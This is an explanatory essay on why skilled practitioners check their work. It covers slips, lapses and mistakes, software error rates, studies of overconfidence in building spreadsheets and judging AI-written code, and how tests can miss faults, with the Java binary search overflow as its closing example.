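# Why skilled practitioners check their work: tests, bounds checks and checklists

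## How skilled people make errors

In skilled work, a check is any step that compares the work with something other than its author's belief that it is right. Airline crews read checklists before take-off. Surgical teams pause before the first cut to confirm the patient's name and the operation. Programmers write tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected output. Most of these people are good at their jobs. They still check because practice makes errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and because people judge their own accuracy badly. Practice also changes the kind of error a person makes. Psychologists and engineers worked this out mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, and researchers now use their terms to study errors in flying, medicine and programming.

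### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He had examined roughly 1,000 incidents, including one in which somebody threw a dirty shirt into the toilet when the laundry basket was in another room. James Reason, a British psychologist, sorts errors by intention in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve their goal, the plan was wrong and the error is a mistake.

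*Reducing Software Developer Human Errors by Improving Situation Awareness* (Nagaria and Hall, 2020) gives an example of each from programming. Typing a command into the wrong window is a slip. Forgetting to save a new build configuration (the settings for assembling the finished program) is a lapse. Describing a bug incorrectly is a mistake, because the developer accurately records a false belief. In the study, seven professional developers kept error diaries over ten days of work. They logged 65 errors, close to one per person per day, and slips and lapses outnumbered mistakes.

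That balance may come partly from the diary method, because a diary holds only the errors its keeper noticed, and mistakes are harder to notice. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason points out that people often cannot say what the ideal plan would have been, so a bad plan can go unnoticed for a long time and remain open to debate even after somebody spots it.

*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) summarises a 1984 experiment in which Allwood followed students step by step as they solved mathematical problems, and counted 327 errors. Without prompting, the students caught 83% of their execution errors, such as a wrong calculation, but only 48% of the errors in their choice of solution method and 25% of the higher-level mathematical errors. Skipped steps made up 9% of all the errors, but the students caught none of them, so they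 accounted for 29% of the errors in the finished work. Norman had already suggested that omissions are hard to notice because, when a person forgets both the action and the intention to do it, little remains to signal that anything went wrong. The percentages for students may not apply to professionals.

### Three levels of performance

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, came to the subject from industrial control. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he had earlier designed the control room of a Danish nuclear reactor and studied how technicians traced problems in electronic circuits. In 1983 he described three levels at which a skilled operator may work.

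At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and the body carries it out as one smooth, automatic pattern. The person pays little attention and usually cannot explain how they do it. A programmer typing a familiar loop is working at this level. At the rule-based level, the person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, as when a programmer sees a well-known error message and applies the usual fix. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a manual, and the person can normally state it. At the knowledge-based level, the person knows no rule that fits, so they have to set an explicit goal, reason from a mental model of how the system works, and try out plans in their head or on the system itself. A team works at this level when two servers show different times and nobody on the team has met the problem before.

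Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and mistakes at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. Reason gives medical and engineering examples of rule-based mistakes. A family doctor in a flu epidemic misapplies a good rule and misses a child's meningitis. A technician rewiring a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster had learned a bad rule, to bend old wires back instead of removing them. Rasmussen illustrated how hard it is to leave rules behind with testimony to the US Congress from operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant about the accident there. One of them recalled that the crew was still trying to decide which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

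The levels describe how a person is working at a given moment, so the same task can be done at different levels. For example, a beginner reasons through or looks up what an expert does without thinking. Rasmussen notes that the boundary between the skill and rule levels depends on training and attention.

### Why practice changes the kind of error

Norman illustrates the mechanism with the example of driving home from work. A learner attends to every gear change and junction. With repetition these actions link together, until the driver needs to specify only the highest-level action. The intention to drive home activates all the component routines, and each one runs when its conditions arise, such as a red light or the completion of the previous routine. The driver can then talk or listen to the radio, and has to pay attention to the driving only at a few critical points. Suppose the driver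 means to stop at a fish shop just off the usual route. The intention to turn must be active at the right junction. If it has faded by then, the familiar sequence continues and the driver goes home without stopping. Only someone who has learned the route can make this kind of error.

Interruptions also cause errors, because a person returning to a task has to work out where they left off. A practised person may have paid so little attention to the earlier steps that they don't remember doing them. Reason gives the example of a bather who cannot say whether they have put the shampoo on yet. A wrong guess leads the person to skip a step or repeat one. A missing cue can also make someone skip a step, even without an interruption. In a well-learned sequence each step prompts the next, so if the usual prompt is missing, nothing else reminds the person to do a step they have done thousands of times.

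Reason calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled" and attributes about 40% of absent-minded slips to strong habits taking over from the intended action. In one such slip in 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker and struck a low railway bridge, killing six people.

*What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital*, an interview study of nurses, describes a nurse with more than five years' experience who saw a new prescription for codeine but, being busy, gave the patient co-codamol, the drug he had taken until then. It also describes a newly qualified nurse who misunderstood how to spread "when required" doses over 24 hours. These errors fit the theory, but systematic measurements of how errors change with skill are harder to find. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*,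 an analysis of accidents in South Korea from 2010 to 2017, calls it well known that skilled workers are more prone to slips and lapses and unskilled workers to mistakes. The study could not test this because the accident reports did not record how skilled the workers were.

*Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, by Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, examines a random fifth of the reports on airline operations that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme, received in 2001. Of the 1,299 reports in this sample, 105 described a memory error. Pilots made the error in 75 of them, about 6% of the sample, and maintenance staff or air traffic controllers made it in the rest.

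Only one of the 75 reports involved a crew recalling the wrong information, which was another aircraft's clearance. In the other 74, crews forgot to carry out an intention at the right moment. In the largest group, 27 reports, they lacked an adequate cue. Thirteen crews, for instance, landed without clearance. Approach controllers normally tell a crew to switch to the tower's radio frequency at once, so the instruction itself serves as the prompt. In the cases that Nowinski and colleagues examined most closely, the controller had told the crew to switch later in the approach. By then the crew was busy and nobody reminded them by radio. Most noticed soon after touchdown, when landing prompted them to change to the ground frequency and they found the radio still on the approach frequency. In 14 other reports, pilots followed a habit instead of a new instruction. One crew forgot a change to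 their flight plan and continued along an airway they used three or four times a week.

Nowinski and colleagues conclude that such errors don't indicate poor expertise, because they result from the way normal memory handles routine work. Almost none of the errors were failures to recall information, which supports this conclusion because it shows that the pilots had not forgotten how to fly. But the reports cannot settle the question, because the analysis did not compare experienced pilots with inexperienced ones. The 6% figure is also not a rate per flight, since pilots choose what to report. The researchers thought they had probably counted far too few memory errors, because many reports lacked the detail needed to identify them.

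### What developers say about their own errors

In *How Software Developers Mitigate their Errors when Developing Code*, Nagaria and Hall used the same theory to interview 27 professional developers, 14 of whom had more than ten years in the industry. The interviewer explained eight kinds of skill-based error from Reason's work, using household examples to avoid suggesting answers, and asked each developer for instances from their own work.

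| Kind of error | What happens | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual confusion | On autopilot, a person accepts a rough match for the right object | 13 |
| Omission | A person thinks the task is further along than it is and skips a step | 9 |
| Repetition | A person thinks the task is less far along and redoes a step | 8 |
| Reversal | A detour from the sequence leads a person to undo earlier steps | 6 |
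| Omission after interruption | An outside event drives a step out of mind | 6 |
| Reduced intentionality | The purpose fades between intending and acting | 6 |
| Interference | Two plans in progress become entangled | 5 |
| Double capture | A closely related habit runs unintentionally | 4 |

The programmers' errors resemble the missed turning. One developer described running queries on the live database while believing it was the test copy. Another, who also used Python, closed a conditional statement in Python's style in a template language that required a different ending, and the page did not appear.

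The developers blamed errors on the complexity of the development environment, with its many languages, tools and windows, 16 times and on lost concentration 13 times. They mentioned problems with requirements eight times and switching between tasks six times. Nagaria and Hall also counted 58 mentions of remedies that developers carry out personally, such as focusing harder or putting on headphones. One developer's whole remedy was "Just by remembering." Developers mentioned team processes 57 times, most often checklists (12), code reviews (nine) and testing (eight). They mentioned tools 28 times and management ten times.

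Nagaria and Hall doubt that willpower will help much without support from tools and processes, and the account of skilled action above gives reason to agree. Routine work is fast because it does not need continuous attention, and a resolution to attend continuously will lapse when the next interesting problem comes up. However, the counts record only what developers mentioned and do not measure what works. The volunteers, recruited through word of mouth and social media, spoke from memory, and questions about their own errors may have steered them towards personal remedies.

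### Ignorance, ineptitude and the particular case

In *Toward a theory of medical fallibility* (1975), the philosophers Samuel Gorovitz and Alasdair MacIntyre consider which medical errors deserve blame. They begin with a view they attribute to natural scientists, that every error comes from either ignorance or ineptitude. Ignorance means the limits of what the science has so far discovered, and ineptitude means wilfulness or negligence in the person applying it.

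They argue that this leaves out a source of error that no general science could remove. Laws describe what things of a kind have in common. That is enough to predict that an ice cube will melt in an oven, because one ice cube is much like another. But each hurricane has its own history and constantly interacts with uncontrolled surroundings, from sea temperatures to melting icebergs, so predicting one perfectly would take a complete description of the world. They say patients resemble hurricanes. For example, they put the risk of a dangerous reaction to smallpox vaccination at one in 1,200, and no doctor could tell in advance which patient would have it. A physician who knew every general truth of medicine would therefore still harm some patients, and so "injury is no proof of culpability".

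One obvious objection is that this is still ignorance, but of a patient's particular circumstances instead of the laws. Gorovitz and MacIntyre reply that explanations based on laws and starting conditions suit laboratories and other closed settings, but misdescribe things that are open to their surroundings. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the missing facts are still facts that somebody lacks. However, a gap that research will close differs in practice from one that will be there for every new patient. Minogue (1982), in *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals*, objected that their theory makes some error a necessary consequence of inductive reasoning, found the results counter-intuitive, and proposed a different philosophical basis.

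The scheme also doesn't account well for the airline crews' errors. A pilot who forgets to change frequency knew what to do, and nothing about that particular flight was unforeseeable. That leaves negligence, an explanation that Nowinski and colleagues reject. A full list of the sources of error needs a separate entry for the slips and lapses of competent people.

Programs are harder to predict than an ice cube but easier than a hurricane, because anyone with access can read a program's whole text, but the users, networks and other programs around it vary without limit. Gorovitz and MacIntyre complained that doctors kept no systematic record of their errors, and said British horse-racing correspondents were the only profession they knew of that fully published its failures. Software engineers have counted their own errors for decades, although the counts need careful reading.

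### Faults, failures and what a check can compare

A fault is a mistake in a program's code, and a failure is when the running program behaves wrongly. Suppose a colleague interrupts a developer, who loses track and forgets to give a variable its starting value. The code now contains a fault, but it may cause no failure for years. Derek Jones points out on his blog Shape of Code that the user's input has to lead the program to the faulty code, and the wrong value then has to survive all the later steps and reach the output.

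Programmers work from a mental model of the program, meaning what they believe it does and why it works. One of Nagaria and Hall's developers said that an interruption makes you drop part of the model on the floor, though you usually find it again later. A false model is more troublesome than a partly forgotten one because it leads to mistakes that look right when the programmer rereads the code with the same false belief.

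Engineers distinguish verification, which compares a program with its specification, from validation, which compares the specification with what people need. Suppose a payroll program's specification starts overtime pay after 40 hours a week, while the employment contracts start it after 37. A program that follows the specification passes verification and still underpays staff. Testing against the specification can't reveal the problem, but someone who knows the contracts might see it in a minute. For this kind of reason, one interviewee's team routinely had a client, a user or a product specialist look at a running copy of the software.

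### Error rates and the number of chances to err

Published rates of error per line of code differ widely. At the high end, O'Reilly's *Projecting Defects*, a textbook chapter, states that experienced engineers typically inject 50 to 250 defects per 1,000 lines, including those they later remove. At the low end, eWeek reported a 2003 *IEEE Software* survey of 104 projects that found 15 defects per 100,000 lines in the first year of use. Intermediate figures appear in Panko (2008), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, in *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) (which cites software inspections from the 1990s), in lecture slides from Colorado State University (2025), and in Horner and Symons's work on software error in science.

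| What the count covers | Per 1,000 lines | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All defects that engineers inject while writing | 50–250 | O'Reilly |
| Errors in writing lines of code, from research on human error | 20–50 | Panko |
| Lines in which inspectors found a major error | 14–28 | *Sarbanes-Oxley* |
| Defects present when unit testing (tests of separate parts) begins | 16 | Colorado State University |
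| Errors remaining after as much testing as is practicable | about 10 | Horner and Symons |
| Defects at release, commonly cited figure | 2 | Colorado State University |
| Defects at release, highly tested programs | 0.33 | Colorado State University |
| Defects that users reported in the first year | 0.15 | eWeek |

The top figure in the table is at least 300 times the bottom one, mostly because defects were counted at different stages. Developers remove many defects before anyone else sees the code, testers remove more, and users report only faults that cause a failure they notice. Even careful counts can be wrong. The survey's first published figure was a fifth of the final one because the researchers had treated blank answers as zeros. The sources also disagree in ways that the stage of counting doesn't explain. Horner and Symons put the defect rate after thorough testing at five times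 the rate the Colorado slides give for ordinary released software.

For a programmer deciding whether to check a piece of work, the relevant rate is the one before anybody else has looked. One error per 100 lines is a moderate assumption, below most of the early-stage figures. Let p be the chance of an error on any one line. The chance of getting that line right is 1 − p, and if errors on different lines are independent, the chance of getting n lines right is that number multiplied by itself n times:

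P(no error) = (1 − p)^n

A programmer who gets 99 lines in 100 right has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of writing a 200-line module without an error. The chance is about 50% for 69 lines and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 lines.

Greater skill helps a great deal. A programmer who makes one error per 1,000 lines instead of one per 100 has an 82% chance of writing a 200-line module without errors, up from about 13%. But the chance falls back to about 13% for a 2,000-line program, and better programmers tend to get larger programs to write. A programmer would have to average fewer than one error in about 3,900 lines to be 95% sure of writing 200 correct lines without checking them.

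Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because they cluster in difficult code and on bad days. For the same average rate, clustering leaves more modules free of errors. Suppose half of all 200-line modules were written on good days, with two errors per 1,000 lines, and half on bad days, with 18. The average would still be one error per 100 lines, but about 35% of the modules would have no errors, compared with 13% if errors were independent, and the other 65% would still have at least one.

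## Why practitioners misjudge their own accuracy

People notice many of their errors while they work, and the errors that remain are mostly ones that never felt wrong. Feeling that something is right is therefore weak evidence that it is, so programmers cannot rely on that feeling to decide which modules to check.

### Why an unnoticed error feels like no error

Suppose a programmer thinks JavaScript numbers months from 1 and enters 12 for December. JavaScript's date function numbers them from 0, so it produces a date in January of the next year without an error message. Rereading the line won't reveal the mistake, because the programmer still thinks 12 means December. They can find it by printing the date, since the output doesn't depend on what they believe.

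Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, uses an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, and they feel as sure of it as they would of a subtraction they got right. They have solved an easier problem without noticing. The right answer is five cents, because with a ten-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

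Allwood also found that many of the errors students missed while solving mathematical problems had aroused no suspicion. But the students sometimes reviewed their recent work for no particular reason, and Panko notes that these reviews caught many errors they had not suspected. Someone who checks only when something seems wrong would have missed those errors.

A wrong belief can also keep people from noticing evidence against it. For *Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, researchers watched ten developers at an American startup for up to an hour each. One had written a query function that returned nothing, and he suspected the query's syntax was wrong. He became so absorbed in changing the syntax that he didn't notice his editor had stopped colouring the code, a sign that the programming environment itself had failed. The researchers linked 46% of the 2,084 actions they recorded to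 some cognitive bias. The developers later undid or discarded 80% of those actions, compared with about 30% of the rest. The labelling may explain part of that difference, because an action looks more biased once it has failed.

A quick look over finished work tends to raise people's confidence whether or not they find errors. Panko describes spreadsheet developers who glance through their results to see whether the numbers look reasonable. If they find a few errors, they feel they are good at finding them, and if they find none, they feel there are none. Finding errors should make them more cautious, because in experiments, people who inspected a spreadsheet alone, cell by cell, caught about half of the errors. At that rate, a developer who has found six errors should expect about six more.

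### Brown and Gould's experienced developers

In *An Experimental Study of People Creating Spreadsheets* (Brown and Gould, 1987), nine experienced developers each built three spreadsheets from written descriptions. *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory* (Kruck and Sheetz) reports that the developers worked at IBM and had one to five years' experience. They thought the problems were simpler than their usual work. All nine made at least one error, yet on average they were "quite confident" that their spreadsheets were accurate.

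Later accounts disagree about how many of the 27 spreadsheets were wrong. Kruck and Sheetz give 44%, which would be 12 spreadsheets. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, gives 63%, which would be 17. Panko (2016) attributes the difference to omissions, such as a missing cost, which only the higher figure includes. The 63% may instead be a count of errors divided by the number of spreadsheets, since Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, report that Brown and Gould observed 17 errors in all. The lower figure is safer to use, and it still means that confident professionals got more than four in ten spreadsheets wrong on problems they considered easy.

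It is harder to say how overconfident they were, because "quite confident" was the fourth point on a five-point scale and doesn't correspond to a specific chance of error. Panko therefore asked the people in his own experiments for a probability.

### Panko's two experiments

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. If they give each of 100 spreadsheets a 10% chance of containing an error, about 10 should contain one. A simple measure of overconfidence is their average stated chance of being right minus the share of their work that is right.

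In Panko's first experiment, 80 students of management information systems built a two-year income forecast for a company selling slow cookers. Thirty-five worked alone and 45 in groups of three. Afterwards the students estimated the chance that they or their group had made an error.

Students working alone put the chance that their spreadsheet contained an error at 18% on average, and half of them said 10% or less. Errors turned up in 86% of their spreadsheets (30 out of 35), 68 percentage points more than their average estimate. Members of groups put their chance of error at 13%, and 27% of the groups (four out of 15) made one, a gap of 14 points. The groups were better calibrated only because they made fewer errors, since their members were slightly more confident than the students who worked alone.

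The average shows that the students as a whole were overconfident, but any one student who said 10% might have been among the five who succeeded. When Panko showed one class the results, he asked those who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they were among the few who had got it right. Well over half did, even though they now knew how often students failed at the task.

Panko and Halverson compared individuals with groups of three and found that how smoothly the work went was a poor guide to its accuracy. The groups whose work went most smoothly, and whose members were most satisfied with it, were more likely than other groups to have made errors.

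Panko's second experiment tested whether a warning would help. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets: the income forecast with a capital purchase added, which was the harder task, and a bid to build a wall. Panko warned 28 of them in writing that 80% of earlier students had made errors on the harder task and 40% on the easier one. The other 27 received no warning.

Before starting, the warned students estimated their chance of error at 56% on average, and the others at 37%. Both groups grew more confident as they worked, and by the end the averages were 43% and 31%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The table gives the final estimates for each task.

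| Task | Group | Average estimate of own chance of error | Spreadsheets with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | No warning | 30% | 85% |
| Harder | Warned | 52% | 68% |
| Easier | No warning | 31% | 52% |
| Easier | Warned | 34% | 46% |

Seven of the 28 warned students (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the other 27 (7%). Panko calls this encouraging, but the difference rests on a few students. If the warning had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the warned students about 4% of the time. Counting gaps in either direction raises the figure to 7.5%, above the usual 5% threshold. Neither task shows a clear improvement on its own. There is better evidence for a more modest effect, in which a warning lowers people's confidence before they start and doing the work then restores some of it.

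The students' estimates also appear inconsistent. On average, they put the chance of an error in any one cell at 12.5%. The model solution had 25 cells for the easier task and 42 for the harder one, so if errors in different cells were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 96.5% and 99.6% respectively. Yet the students put the chance of an error in a whole spreadsheet at only 49% on average before they started and 38% after they finished. People apparently don't account for how a small risk grows with repetition, and a programmer who thinks about one line at a time could misjudge a module in the same way.

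### What carries over to professionals

Panko's subjects were students with little experience of building spreadsheets at work. Experience does reduce errors. Panko cites several studies in which inexperienced people made about twice as many errors as experienced ones. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) compared 13 professionals with 34 students and found that the professionals' correction rate for faulty formulas was 16% to 25% higher. On the wall task, Panko and Sprague found errors in 35% of spreadsheets by undergraduates and 24% of those by business students with at least 250 hours' experience. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a real improvement.

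Confidence also seems to rise with experience. In a survey for *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users in identifying spreadsheets errors?* (2008), 83% of professionals believed the spreadsheets they used were free of errors, compared with 65% of a less experienced control group. The survey didn't check whether either group was right. Panko combines several sets of detailed inspections, which together found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets in real use. Powell and colleagues doubt such figures because most of the underlying studies did not define errors or describe the method for finding them.

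Powell and colleagues also warn against applying laboratory error rates to ordinary work. In the laboratory, one person builds a spreadsheet quickly and nobody uses it again, while a company's spreadsheet is usually larger, takes a team longer to build, and is used repeatedly. The 68-point gap therefore applies only to one group of students doing one task. Brown and Gould's results are better evidence that professionals are overconfident too, but don't show by how much.

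### Hard tasks and statistical artefacts

The students who received no warning were almost equally confident about both finished spreadsheets, although they got the harder one wrong much more often. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. As tasks get harder, accuracy falls, but confidence falls only slightly, so people are most overconfident on the tasks they are most likely to get wrong. Panko describes it as the most consistent finding in laboratory research on overconfidence.

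Most students in an earlier experiment could not handle the capital purchase correctly, which suggests one reason. A student who doesn't know, for example, that a company spreads the cost of a machine over several years has no reason to hesitate, and may even finish sooner by leaving out the calculation.

Some of what researchers measure as overconfidence could be a statistical artefact. Suppose programmers get 70% of modules right and their average confidence is also 70%, but it varies at random, so that they say 60% for half the modules and 80% for the rest. They will look overconfident on the modules marked 80% and underconfident on those marked 60%, because about 70% of each group is right. Sorting tasks by results can create a false hard-easy effect in a similar way. If two tasks are equally hard but people happen to do badly on one, that task will look harder, and their unchanged confidence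 will look excessive.

Random variation of this kind cannot explain Panko's main result. He compared the average estimate with the overall error rate, and high and low estimates largely cancel out in an average. They don't cancel completely when the true rate is as high as 86%, because estimates have more room to vary downwards than upwards. But even students who picked numbers between 0 and 100% at random would have averaged about 50%, and these students averaged 18%. Panko also used the error rates of earlier students to decide which task was harder, rather than the results of the students making the estimates.

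A stronger objection is that researchers choose the tasks. A student who usually gets simple spreadsheets right might reasonably expect to succeed again, then look overconfident because the researcher picked an unusually difficult problem. This could account for part of the gap in Panko's first experiment. It is less plausible for Brown and Gould's developers, who found the problems easier than their normal work. Besides, knowing that their confidence would have been justified on a different module does little to help someone decide whether to check this one.

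### Confidence in AI-assisted code

Programmers can misjudge code written by a language model, even though their own false beliefs didn't produce its errors. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements in code that a condition must hold when the program runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If each judgement was a plain yes or no, they accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions. Given equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions, an accepted one would then have a 59% chance of being correct, compared with 50% for one picked at random. Poor explanations accompanying the assertions could make programmers less accurate and more confident.

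That experiment used short statements that the programmers had not asked for, and programmers may judge code they wrote or requested differently. Other studies from 2026 recorded what people believed about AI-written code but did not measure whether it was correct. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), software engineering students rated 82% of 962 AI outputs as perfect, and were less confident in their evaluations when they saw minor flaws. Their ratings don't show how many flaws they missed. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, found that 99% had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and only a quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Checking the results instead of the code is not clearly safer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites one earlier study in which people successfully checked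 AI-generated data analyses by inspecting the data by eye, and another in which doing so led to overconfidence in wrong results.

### How feedback improves calibration

*Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (Thorne and Ball, 2008) cites studies that found overconfidence among physicians and clinical psychologists. In some other occupations, experts judge their own accuracy well. According to Panko, James Shanteau found in 1992 that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they receive consistent, detailed feedback on their errors. Expert bridge players, for instance, see how each hand turns out and analyse it, and their confidence matches their results. Blackjack dealers also see many hands, but their job doesn't require them to think about the outcomes, and they are no better calibrated at blackjack than anyone else.

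Occupations differ in more than feedback, so this comparison cannot prove that feedback makes the difference. Experiments in which researchers supplied the feedback provide stronger evidence. Panko cites one by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in which people answered a long series of questions, were told after each one whether they were right, and became less overconfident. In another, by Arkes and colleagues (1987), people stopped being overconfident after feedback on five deceptively difficult problems. Panko's own warning was a weaker substitute for such feedback, because it told students about other people's errors.

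A lack of feedback may also explain why spreadsheet developers remain so confident. Few of them test their finished work in detail, so they rarely learn what they got wrong. Professional programmers have more opportunities to learn about their errors, because testing and formal code inspection produce records of them. Some also keep their own records using the Personal Software Process, a method devised by the software engineer Watts Humphrey, and Panko says the results typically shock them.

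A programmer can use checks to learn their own error rate as well as to find particular errors. To measure calibration, they need to write down an estimate before each check, because afterwards it is easy to believe they had doubts all along. Suppose a programmer gives each of 50 modules a 10% chance of containing a fault, and checks then find faults in 20. The programmer expected five, so their future estimates for similar work should be about four times as high.

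A short record of checked work isn't enough to establish someone's accuracy. A programmer who has checked 20 modules and found no faults might still have a true fault rate of nearly 14%, since at that rate a run of 20 clean modules would occur about one time in 20. Checks also miss faults. If 20 of 50 modules are faulty but the programmer's tests detect only 60% of faulty modules, the tests will flag 12, and a programmer who assumes those are all the faulty modules will estimate a fault rate of 24% when it is 40%.

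## Tests: comparing what a program does with what it should do

A programmer's confidence that a module works is weak evidence that it does, so programmers also test it. They choose an input, get the expected output from some source, run the program and compare the two outputs. For example, to test a function that recognises leap years, a programmer might enter 2024, expect the answer "yes" and check whether the function returns that. An error in any of these four steps can let a faulty program pass.

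### How a faulty program passes a test

Suppose the programmer believes that every fourth year is a leap year. In fact, century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. Code based on the programmer's belief is wrong, but it passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2025 because the belief matches the calendar in those years.

If the programmer does think of trying 1900, the test still needs a correct expected output. Testers call the source of that output the test oracle. Here the oracle is the programmer, who wrongly expects "yes", gets "yes" and records a pass. Checking a published calendar would have exposed the fault. Code and oracle can also share a mistake in a less obvious way. The programmer who thinks that 12 means December in JavaScript may use the same date function to build the expected date, so the test compares one January date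 with another. For some programs, such as a new climate simulation, no independent answer exists. The simulation's developers instead compare it with other simulations or check that it obeys known laws, such as the conservation of energy.

A test run may differ from real use. If a program takes the year from the computer's clock, testers will try only the current year unless they change the clock. Timing can differ too. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. Of these, 51 would not always recur when the system received the same inputs in the same order, usually because they also depended on timing. For some of the 51, adding one line of code to record what the program was doing could change the timing enough to prevent the failure.

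The comparison at the end of a test can be too loose or too strict. A test that checks only that the leap-year function returns some answer will pass for every year, even when the answer is wrong. Most programming languages calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so a test that requires exactly 0.3 will fail even though nothing is wrong. Programmers who see many false alarms like this may start to ignore failures.

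### Where the inputs and expected outputs come from

Programmers use several kinds of test, which differ mainly in how they get their inputs and their oracle.

| Kind of test | Source of the inputs | Source of the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Example test | A person picks them | A person works it out, looks it up or takes it from the specification |
| Regression test | Earlier tests, and inputs that once caused a failure | An earlier version's output, or the corrected output |
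| Property-based test | A tool generates them, within limits that the programmer sets | A general rule that every output must obey |
| Fuzzing | A tool generates them in huge numbers, often by corrupting valid ones | Usually just the rule that the program must not crash or hang |

Programmers rerun regression tests after every change to see whether it broke something that used to work. Such breakages are common enough to justify the effort. Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, examined 200 reports of errors that had survived into operation in two large software systems for military aircraft. In 17 of them, somebody had introduced the error while correcting another. But if the earlier version of a program was wrong, a regression test based on it passes as long as the fault remains and fails when somebody fixes it.

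In property-based testing, the programmer writes a rule that every output must satisfy, and a tool can then check it on hundreds of random inputs, so the programmer doesn't need to know the right answer for each one. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the method with QuickCheck, a tool they published in 2000. For a function that searches a list, the rule might be that if the function reports a position, the wanted item is at that position, and if it reports that the item is absent, a slow search through the whole list doesn't find it either. The rule has to be strong enough to catch wrong outputs. If the only rule for a sorting function is that its output must be in order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass.

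Fuzzing needs even less knowledge of the program. In 1990, Barton Miller and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed between a quarter and a third of them, without having to work out the expected output for any input. But a fuzzer that checks only for crashes will not detect that a payroll program is paying everybody the wrong amount.

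### The fault in binary search

Binary search finds an item in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. It takes about 30 steps to search a billion elements. In his book *Programming Pearls*, the computer scientist Jon Bentley used it to show how to write a program correctly. He proved that his version was right and then tested it. Joshua Bloch, who as a new doctoral student had watched Bentley dissect a classmate's broken attempt, later wrote the version in Java's standard library. Both men had written the same fault. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reports that it lay in the library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. It was in this line:

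    int mid = (low + high) / 2;

Here low and high are the positions at the two ends of the stretch still to search. Java stores each of them in 32 bits, which can hold whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Suppose a programmer uses this line to search the part of a very large array from low = 1,200,000,000 to high = 1,500,000,000. Both numbers fit in 32 bits, and so does the correct midpoint, 1,350,000,000. But the sum, 2,700,000,000, does not. The computer keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the result, which in this case amounts to subtracting 2^32:

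2,700,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,594,967,296

Half of that is −797,483,648, so the program next tries to read an element at a negative position. Java stops the program with an error message, but in C the result is unpredictable.

The smallest array that can fail has 2^30 + 1 elements (1,073,741,825). Java counts positions from 0, so the last position in an array of n elements is n − 1. Low and high can both reach it, so their largest sum is 2(n − 1). With 2^30 elements, that is 2^31 − 2, one less than the largest number that fits. With one more element, the sum is 2^31 and overflows. Bloch's post gives the threshold as 2^30, which is one element too low. At the smallest failing size, only a search that narrows to the last element goes wrong, so someone who built such an array and looked up a few items in the middle would have seen correct answers. With 1.5 billion elements, every search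 for an item beyond the middle fails at the second step.

One fix is to write mid = low + (high − low) / 2. In the example, this adds half of 300,000,000 to low and never produces a number larger than high. Bloch also offered a fix for C, but said programmers could only strongly suspect, not know, that the search was now free of bugs. In 2008 he corrected the C version after Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out that it still added two signed numbers, and that the C standard does not define the result when such a sum overflows.

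Bentley and Bloch had both assumed that a computer's integers behave like whole numbers, which have no upper limit. This was a mistake rather than a slip, because each man wrote the line he meant to write. Bentley described the line as setting the midpoint to the average of the two ends, rounded down. That is true of whole numbers, and his proof assumed whole numbers too, so it could not expose the difference. Bentley had partly seen this gap, since Bertrand Meyer, a professor of software engineering, notes in Communications of the ACM that Bentley called his proof unfinished by some standards because it left open how to show that no number would grow too large for the machine.

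Tests missed the fault because nobody had tried a large enough array. Their oracle was good enough, since anyone would have noticed a crash or a wrong position. Bloch says a billion elements was inconceivable in the 1980s. An array of that many four-byte numbers takes up just over four gigabytes, more than a 32-bit computer can address. Property-based testing and fuzzing would probably have missed the fault too, because these tools generate mostly small inputs so that they can try many of them.

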